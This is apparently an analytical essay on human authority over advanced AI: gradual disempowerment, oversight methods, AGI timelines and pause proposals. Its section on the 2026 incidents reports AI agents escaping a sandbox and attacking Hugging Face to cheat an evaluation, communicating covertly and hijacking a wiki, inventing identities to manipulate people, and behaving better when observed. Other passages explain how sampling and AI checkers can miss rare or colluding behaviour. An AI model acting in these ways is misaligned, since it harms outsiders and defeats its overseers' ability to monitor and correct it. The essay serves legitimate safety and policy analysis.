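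### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humanity would still have an income, because people own the chips and factories by default. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them could push the wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them heavily. The result would be extreme inequality, with economic power held by very few people.

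The essay takes the same view of the state. It questions how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, would lose power if they had AI that told them truthfully where events were heading. Only a few dozen people would need to agree, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. The essay's guess is that humanity as a whole is ten times less likely to lose power in this way than to suffer either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that works against its users' intentions.

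That figure is only a guess, but the objection behind it is good. Kulveit and colleagues explain convincingly why most people might lose influence, but they are less convincing on why the owners would. Someone outside the elite might notice little difference between an outcome where the owners keep their influence and one where they lose it, but the two call for different remedies. If a few people are gaining power, the remedy is to restrain them, and keeping clerks employed in ministries would not do that.

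Ownership is also a weaker protection than it looks. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends depends on courts and police to enforce her claim to them. And people can hold a title without controlling anything. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. However, Parliament's supporters beheaded one king in 1649 and their successors drove out another in 1688, so the monarchy's loss of power is at least as much an example of open struggle as of gradual drift.

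Who stays in charge would depend largely on whom a government's AI obeyed. If it served the state as an institution, ministers might find themselves approving decisions they could not change. If it obeyed the president personally, he would no longer need the officials and soldiers who can now refuse his orders. In either case, voters would not be in charge unless the law gave them a way to check what the AI was doing and stop it.

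*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also works out a version of the thesis in which the elite loses power too, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, hundreds of companies sell slightly misaligned AI, which does not quite pursue its users' interests. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. More cautious people use AI less, start fewer companies and own a shrinking part of the economy. Accurate warnings are available, but most people would rather not hear them. This version assumes more than the original argument, because it needs both imperfect AI and a culture that excuses it. It is also harder to dismiss, since people already choose entertainment and news in much the same way.

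The essay's other objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good. If an AI is more competent than a minister and shares citizens' goals, citizens may get more of what they want by letting it decide. That is true, but the difficulty then is finding out whether the AI does share their goals.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the thesis treats people as onlookers, since all its feedback loops make matters worse and none leads anyone to fight back. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the people AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so a single worldwide slide seems unlikely.

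Resistance of this kind would probably change the course of events, but a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will lose that leverage as AI improves, and they also expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain a revolt. Opposition would then be most effective early, while companies and governments still depend on the people opposing them.

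### Why capability might not become power

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the picture of AI as a superior species. People today can alter the climate because they have knowledge and tools that their prehistoric ancestors, with much the same brains, lacked. Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

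Kapoor and Narayanan divide the route to disaster into two steps. First AI turns its capability into power, and then people lose control of it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful AI the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capability may grow indefinitely but think people can keep it from becoming power.

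They oppose having a person approve every action. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person would either start approving actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods engineers already use for other complex systems. An AI agent gets access only to what its task requires. Automatic cut-offs stop it when it crosses a set limit, important actions stay reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI monitors more capable AI. Periodic audits check for faults nobody anticipated.

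People would spend more of their time on this work and on specifying what they want. Kapoor and Narayanan compare the change with industrialisation, which turned much manual labour into monitoring and repairing machines. They expect companies to pay for good control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Waymo, for example, was cautious in developing self-driving cars and did well, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and shut down.

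The car industry is a favourable example, because everyone can see a crash and knows whose car it was. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that markets and regulators did much worse with social media, whose harms are hard to trace. They also leave out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions may be strongest, because keeping people in the loop could lose a battle and a better safety record would not make up for the defeat.

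When Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with people using AI, they also assume that people use it well. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people often did not. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people can hardly improve on AI at chess, but they expect such cases to be rare. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Rough parity with superforecasters in 2026 is compatible with that prediction. A clear and lasting lead over teams of trained forecasters would refute it and make their wider view of control much harder to defend.

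In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeats the pair's earlier concession that self-improving AI could overturn their framework. Testing new methods of control takes time, so the dispute over whether people can stay in charge depends partly on the dispute over how fast AI research will accelerate.

### Checking work one could not do

Whether people can supervise AI in the way Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind depends on the task. People can often judge work they could not do themselves. For example, someone who cannot solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, because checking takes much less skill than solving.

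Mathematics offers the best case for people staying in charge of more capable systems. A proof checker is a fairly simple program that confirms that every line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof passed such a check, so mathematicians could trust the result before they understood the argument. An AI cannot get a false theorem past a sound checker, however capable it is, whereas human review adds less and less as the AI improves.

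Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Similarly, engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but the program may do harm that the specification did not rule out. Outside mathematics and software, checking is slower and relies more on judgement.

| Work | How a less capable person can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
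| A mathematical proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the theorem states what was meant |
| A computer program | Test it, or prove that it meets a specification | Needs that nobody wrote down |
| Daily forecasts | Compare them with what happened | Skill at predicting rare events |
| A new treatment | Run a trial | Effects that appear years later |
| A constitution or a war plan | Compare the arguments of rival advisers | How the alternatives would have turned out |

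Most decisions that matter for authority resemble the last row. Nobody can rerun a country's history with a different constitution, and the people who chose the original may be dead or out of power by the time its effects are clear.

Supervisors can also inspect a sample of an AI's actions. If a share p of them are harmful, and an inspector can recognise harm when she sees it, the chance that she finds at least one case among k random checks is

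1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one in 100 of an AI's actions is harmful, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action. If one in a million is harmful, the same chance requires about three million checks. Sampling therefore finds common faults well but can easily miss a rare action that would be disastrous the first time. This calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way whether or not it is being checked.

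A third possibility is to have other AI systems do the checking. If three checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1% of them. But if half of the actions each checker misses would fool all of them, the three together miss about 5%, and adding more checkers hardly helps. Systems trained on similar data by similar methods may well share such blind spots. Checkers that can communicate might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch.

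Officials could at least measure how well they are supervising. A ministry that never overturns its AI's recommendations may have excellent AI, or its staff may have stopped paying attention. To find out which, it could insert recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the staff reject. Catching nearly all of them, including subtle ones, would be good evidence of real oversight, but if the staff caught few, they would have little real control. The test works only for mistakes that somebody in the ministry can recognise, and human oversight in general has the same limit.

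### The incidents of 2026

AI systems that are not superhuman at everything have already acted outside the limits their developers set. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents left a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say the agents were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

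An article from the University of Sydney blames a gross failure of security governance and sees no sign of an emerging superintelligence. The agents were trying to do well on a test, which explains their behavior without assuming that they wanted power. But a developer that fails to enforce its own limits has still lost some of its authority over the system, whatever the system was trying to achieve. The agents' communication also matters for plans in which many AI systems check one another, because the checkers need to be independent.

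*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a separate evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model's answers often described such an attack as harmful. An AI's statements about right and wrong can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior.

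Newer models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when observed, which would make sampling unreliable. Kapoor and Narayanan regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. This worry would shrink considerably if such methods could predict what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed.

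These incidents are weak evidence about systems far more capable than people. They happened during tests, where Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to discover unreliable behaviour, and the British test ran without some of the usual safeguards. But the tests affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Moody also reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months before the public did about a third case, in which its agents took over an old wiki to exchange messages. This delay matters because regulators and voters can hardly oversee what companies do not disclose.

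According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement warning of a "real risk" that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked for the means to slow development if necessary.

### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it would be a mistake to leave some of the hardest questions of authority until AI becomes trustworthy and wiser than people, if it ever does. Some problems will arrive before then, and others have solutions that are available only for a while. For instance, rival companies or countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but once that is clear, the winner would have little reason to agree.

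MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To illustrate the effect, they imagine past events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have taken a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

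Institutions would have even more trouble than individuals. The American drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. If progress were ten times faster than usual, as much would change in those 15 days as now changes in five months. AI advisers could help people understand events faster, but they could not make a legislature meet sooner or give voters time to change their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend reversible decisions, but these protect people less when each decision builds on the previous one before anybody has seen how that one turned out.

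Acting early has its own risk, because people would be making rules for systems they do not yet understand. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of human influence would become easier to understand as it went on, and that people could use better AI to respond to it. That is a good reason to leave many questions open, including how much of the work of government AI should eventually do, but not to delay deciding who may give orders to the most capable systems, who may inspect them and who can shut them down. People will need those powers to correct whatever else they get wrong.

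## How the length of the timeline changes what should be done

In an emergency, governments could decide within months who has the power to shut down a company's AI. Preparing people through school takes much longer. A child who started school at five in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039. A new curriculum will come too late for her if AGI arrives in 2030, and lessons about living with AGI will have been little use to her if it doesn't arrive until 2200.

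### Years, decades or centuries

The table shows which measures would have time to work in each case. Alignment research tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

| | A few years | Decades | Centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Short courses for adults | New curricula and teachers | Lessons that suit the AI of the day |
| Law | Rules on testing, inspection and shutdown | Tax and benefit reform, treaties | Principles that later generations can amend |
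| Alignment research | Making existing models safer | New methods, and new researchers to test them | Basic science of minds and machines |
| Institutions | More staff for existing agencies | New regulators, public investment funds | Bodies that can outlast their founders |
| First balance question | Who can overrule AI? | How should people share work and income? | Which skills should people keep? |

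If AGI is a few years away, the first priority is deciding how to divide authority between people and AI, because a mistake there may be permanent, while companies can reassign tasks whenever costs change. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready if AGI arrived within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect. They would start immediately with whatever governments can do quickly. Support for workers would have to go through existing systems, which can act fast. In 2020 the United States sent its first pandemic payments about two weeks after passing the law. Building up retraining programmes, or benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, takes years.

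If AGI is decades away, people will spend much of their lives in an economy where machines do a growing share of the work, so work and income become the first problem. There is also time to test ways of overseeing AI before anyone has to rely on them, and for slow projects to produce results. Ord's Forethought essay gives examples from his own life. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field where hundreds of people now work.

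If AGI is centuries away, nobody alive today will decide what to do with it. Americans have amended their constitution 27 times in less than 240 years, so detailed rules written now for AGI would probably fit it badly. People would work for generations alongside AI that was better than them at only some things, much as Licklider imagined. They would need to choose which skills to keep practising so that they could still check the machines.

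A policy that helps if AGI arrives soon can backfire if it arrives later. American limits on exporting advanced chips to China may preserve an American lead in the short term. But Ord points out that by 2035 the limits would have given China an extra incentive to build its own chip industry for 13 years, and that industry might by then be ahead.

### Planning for a wide spread of dates

Nobody knows which case is real. Ord argues that people should therefore have "broad timelines", forecasts that spread the probability over many years. Well-informed experts have looked at the evidence and still disagree, so anyone confident of a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Individual experts' forecasts are also wide, as Kokotajlo's was.

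Disagreement among experts justifies considering a wide range of dates, but not giving every expert equal weight. Forecasters who expected fast progress have mostly done better recently, and METR's report on Anthropic came out eight months after Ord's essay. Both are reasons to put more probability on early dates than he did. Neither rules out late dates, because AI speeding up its own research is weak evidence of how soon it will master other work.

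Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister might pick whichever date suits her, on the grounds that experts consider it possible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The minister might instead wait for the experts to agree, but they may not agree until AGI is almost here and only crude responses are left.

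A government with broad timelines would instead prepare for several dates at once. Ord would put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone suggests, because people would be least prepared then and few people work on the problem now. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that specialists in AI safety may focus on it too much and neglect slower projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project. If the chance is one in two, it would have to do more than twice as much good.

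Long timelines also call for plans that don't depend on present circumstances. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, unemployment may have changed what voters will accept, and people who warned of imminent AGI may have lost credibility. Ord would therefore avoid statements that will look foolish if AGI arrives late.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues give both sides of this argument. If transformative AI came in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050, the early investment would still have paid for expertise and testing that governments could use in the meantime. But preparation takes money from present problems, and badly designed rules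 can protect big companies from new competitors or discourage useful research. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

A simple example shows how the comparison works. Suppose preparing costs 5, being unprepared when AGI arrives costs 100, and preparation prevents the whole loss. If p is the chance of AGI in the period that the preparation covers, preparing pays when

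p × 100 > 5,

which means when p is above 5%. Now suppose the preparation lasts five years and AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't already. For someone whose median is m years away, the chance of arrival within five years is 1 − 2^(−5/m).

| Median wait | Chance within five years | Expected loss if unprepared | Worth paying 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 50 | Yes |
| 20 years | 16% | 16 | Yes |
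| 68 years | 5% | 5 | Break-even |
| 200 years | 1.7% | 1.7 | No |

So a person who expects AGI in decades may still have good reason to prepare now. If the preparation never wears out, even the person in the last row should start now. At 3% interest, delaying the cost by five years would save her only about 0.7, which is less than the expected loss of 1.7 from being caught unprepared during those years.

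The threshold depends on the numbers assumed. If preparation prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10%. A hasty law that does 30 units of damage is worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival is at least 30%. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, spending 5 is worthwhile at a chance of 0.05%. Sarma and colleagues object that the argument can justify almost any precaution if the possible disaster is large enough.

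Policies differ in how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are useful whenever it arrives, such as having officials who understand AI and can test it. Others make sense only on one timeline. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense if AGI will arrive early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it will arrive late. Governments should state which timeline they are assuming and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

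The evidence that should prompt action differs between policies. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be in place before a model's release, based on what it can do. Help for workers can start after jobs are lost, provided the system for delivering it already exists. Research funding should continue regardless, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

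They advise against making the response automatic. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that its developers expected to last, yet no single result changed policy much, and people disagreed about what each one meant. This warning is sensible, but a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A law could instead require officials to publish a new assessment within, say, 60 days of a chosen milestone, without dictating what they do next.

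### Preparing for the wrong technology

The best objection to early preparation is that it may not fit the AI that eventually arrives. If a measure has a three-in-four chance of proving useless, its expected benefit in the example falls from 100 to 25, and the threshold rises from 5% to 20%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a version of this objection to past calls for a pause. He argues that stopping in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now favours slowing down because current models do show the behaviour that researchers need to understand.

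His analogy works for laboratory research but not for institutions. In 2023 governments could have begun training inspectors, protecting whistleblowers and negotiating with China, all of which would be useful now. Sarma and colleagues likewise favour investing in the ability to evaluate AI and track its progress, because these investments don't depend on one design. A system for paying people who lose their jobs would also stay useful whatever kind of machine replaces them. Safety methods that rely on reading a language model's written reasoning would be much less useful if a different kind of system replaced language models. Laws that apply only above a fixed amount of computing power would also be much less useful if later methods reached the same ability with less of it.

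### Building tools instead of AGI

People can influence when AGI arrives as well as prepare for it. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies planned around it, and Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI by 2030 can similarly attract money and researchers that help bring it about. Governments could also try to delay AGI.

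The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, does not want anyone to build AGI until people know how to do so safely. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers this combination uncontrollable, but thinks AI that lacks at least one of the three can remain a tool. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely capable at predicting the shapes of proteins but lacks generality.

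Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Companies would have to account for the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would cap that power, partly through security features built into chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of safer tools would get legal protection.
- The most dangerous systems would need proof of safety before anyone developed them.

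He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Humanity could still choose to build AGI later, once it had the science and institutions to do so safely.

Because tools need users, this plan would preserve more human work than the others. But the line between a tool and AGI is hard to maintain. Developers can turn a chatbot into an autonomous agent by letting it run code and act on the results, and the agents of 2026 already work for hours on many kinds of task. The plan would therefore depend mainly on the caps. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, so Aguirre is wrong to write that the vast majority of experts no longer find it tenable that AGI is decades away. If the panel's forecast is right, strict caps could hold back useful tools for years to prevent something that nobody yet knows how to build.

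### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a delay instead of a ban. In its scenario, called Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to postpone it until 2040. Kokotajlo gives four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. The countries buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself, make companies publish their AI research, and let other companies and countries catch up. They also keep the progress reversible. If the deal collapses, they destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race doesn't resume at a faster pace.

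Plan A delays superintelligence but not AGI. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend". The plan would give people extra years to settle who controls AI, but less time to adapt to losing their work than most surveyed researchers expect.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives three reasons why the delay is not much longer. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years. Cheaper chips would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI in secret. A longer delay would also prolong other dangers that safe AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

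Because neither country trusts the other, the deal depends on verification. Inspectors would watch the few factories that make AI chips and trace existing chips through sales records. Each country would then move its chips to data centres that the other could monitor with equipment that would take one or two years to develop. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

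That calculation depends on how fast algorithms improve. If each year they needed only a third as much computing power to do the same work, as in the recent estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, then after about four years the hidden 1.5% could do what the country's whole stock could do at the start. A secret project would have few chips for experiments, so it would make discoveries more slowly, but it could use whatever the open projects published. The deal would therefore have to restrain research on algorithms as well as chips, and a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

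The planners put the chance of anything like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. The plan's timetable may also be out of date. He and his interviewer discuss an American president making the decision in 2028 or 2029, but in November 2026 the group moved its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. For example, he suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

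### Calls for a pause, and the case against

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. In September 2026 they introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison and that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. In November the investor Geoff Ralston asked the companies to stop without waiting for a law. He argues in *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) that specialised models could still save lives.

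The bill's definition is broader than its name suggests. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so if OpenAI is right that AGI has begun to arrive, the ban could apply to products already on sale.

Amodei opposes pausing AI development but wants to slow it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Because his company sells AI, he has an interest in avoiding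 a ban, though a slowdown would restrict his company too. Critics quoted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) warn that his plan would still allow dangerous progress.

A delay could mean missing out on very large benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million preventable deaths, equal to about 0.7% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would need to lower that chance by more than about 3.7 points. Kokotajlo thinks a careful delay would reduce the danger by far more than that. Someone who thinks the danger is already below 0.7% should oppose a ten-year delay under either assumption,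 because no delay could reduce the danger by enough. The dispute is mostly about how large the risk is and how much extra time would reduce it.

The objection about rivals is harder to answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that under its proposed treaty the United States would give up its lead and inspections might leak sensitive information. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by letting its companies catch up, which is what Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can't resolve this conflict, because they only show whether each side is keeping its promises.

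Kokotajlo replies that Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, so slowing American research would slow them too. The effect would last only until the Chinese companies caught up and then had to decide whether to slow down as well. A short American slowdown therefore risks less than a long one.

Domestic politics may prevent even that. Democrats, whose leaders want a law on AI, will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house.

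Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. That would also be about enough time to develop equipment for monitoring data centres, which would make a longer agreement with China easier to verify. Changing what children learn at school or building up a public fund that could replace people's wages would take longer.
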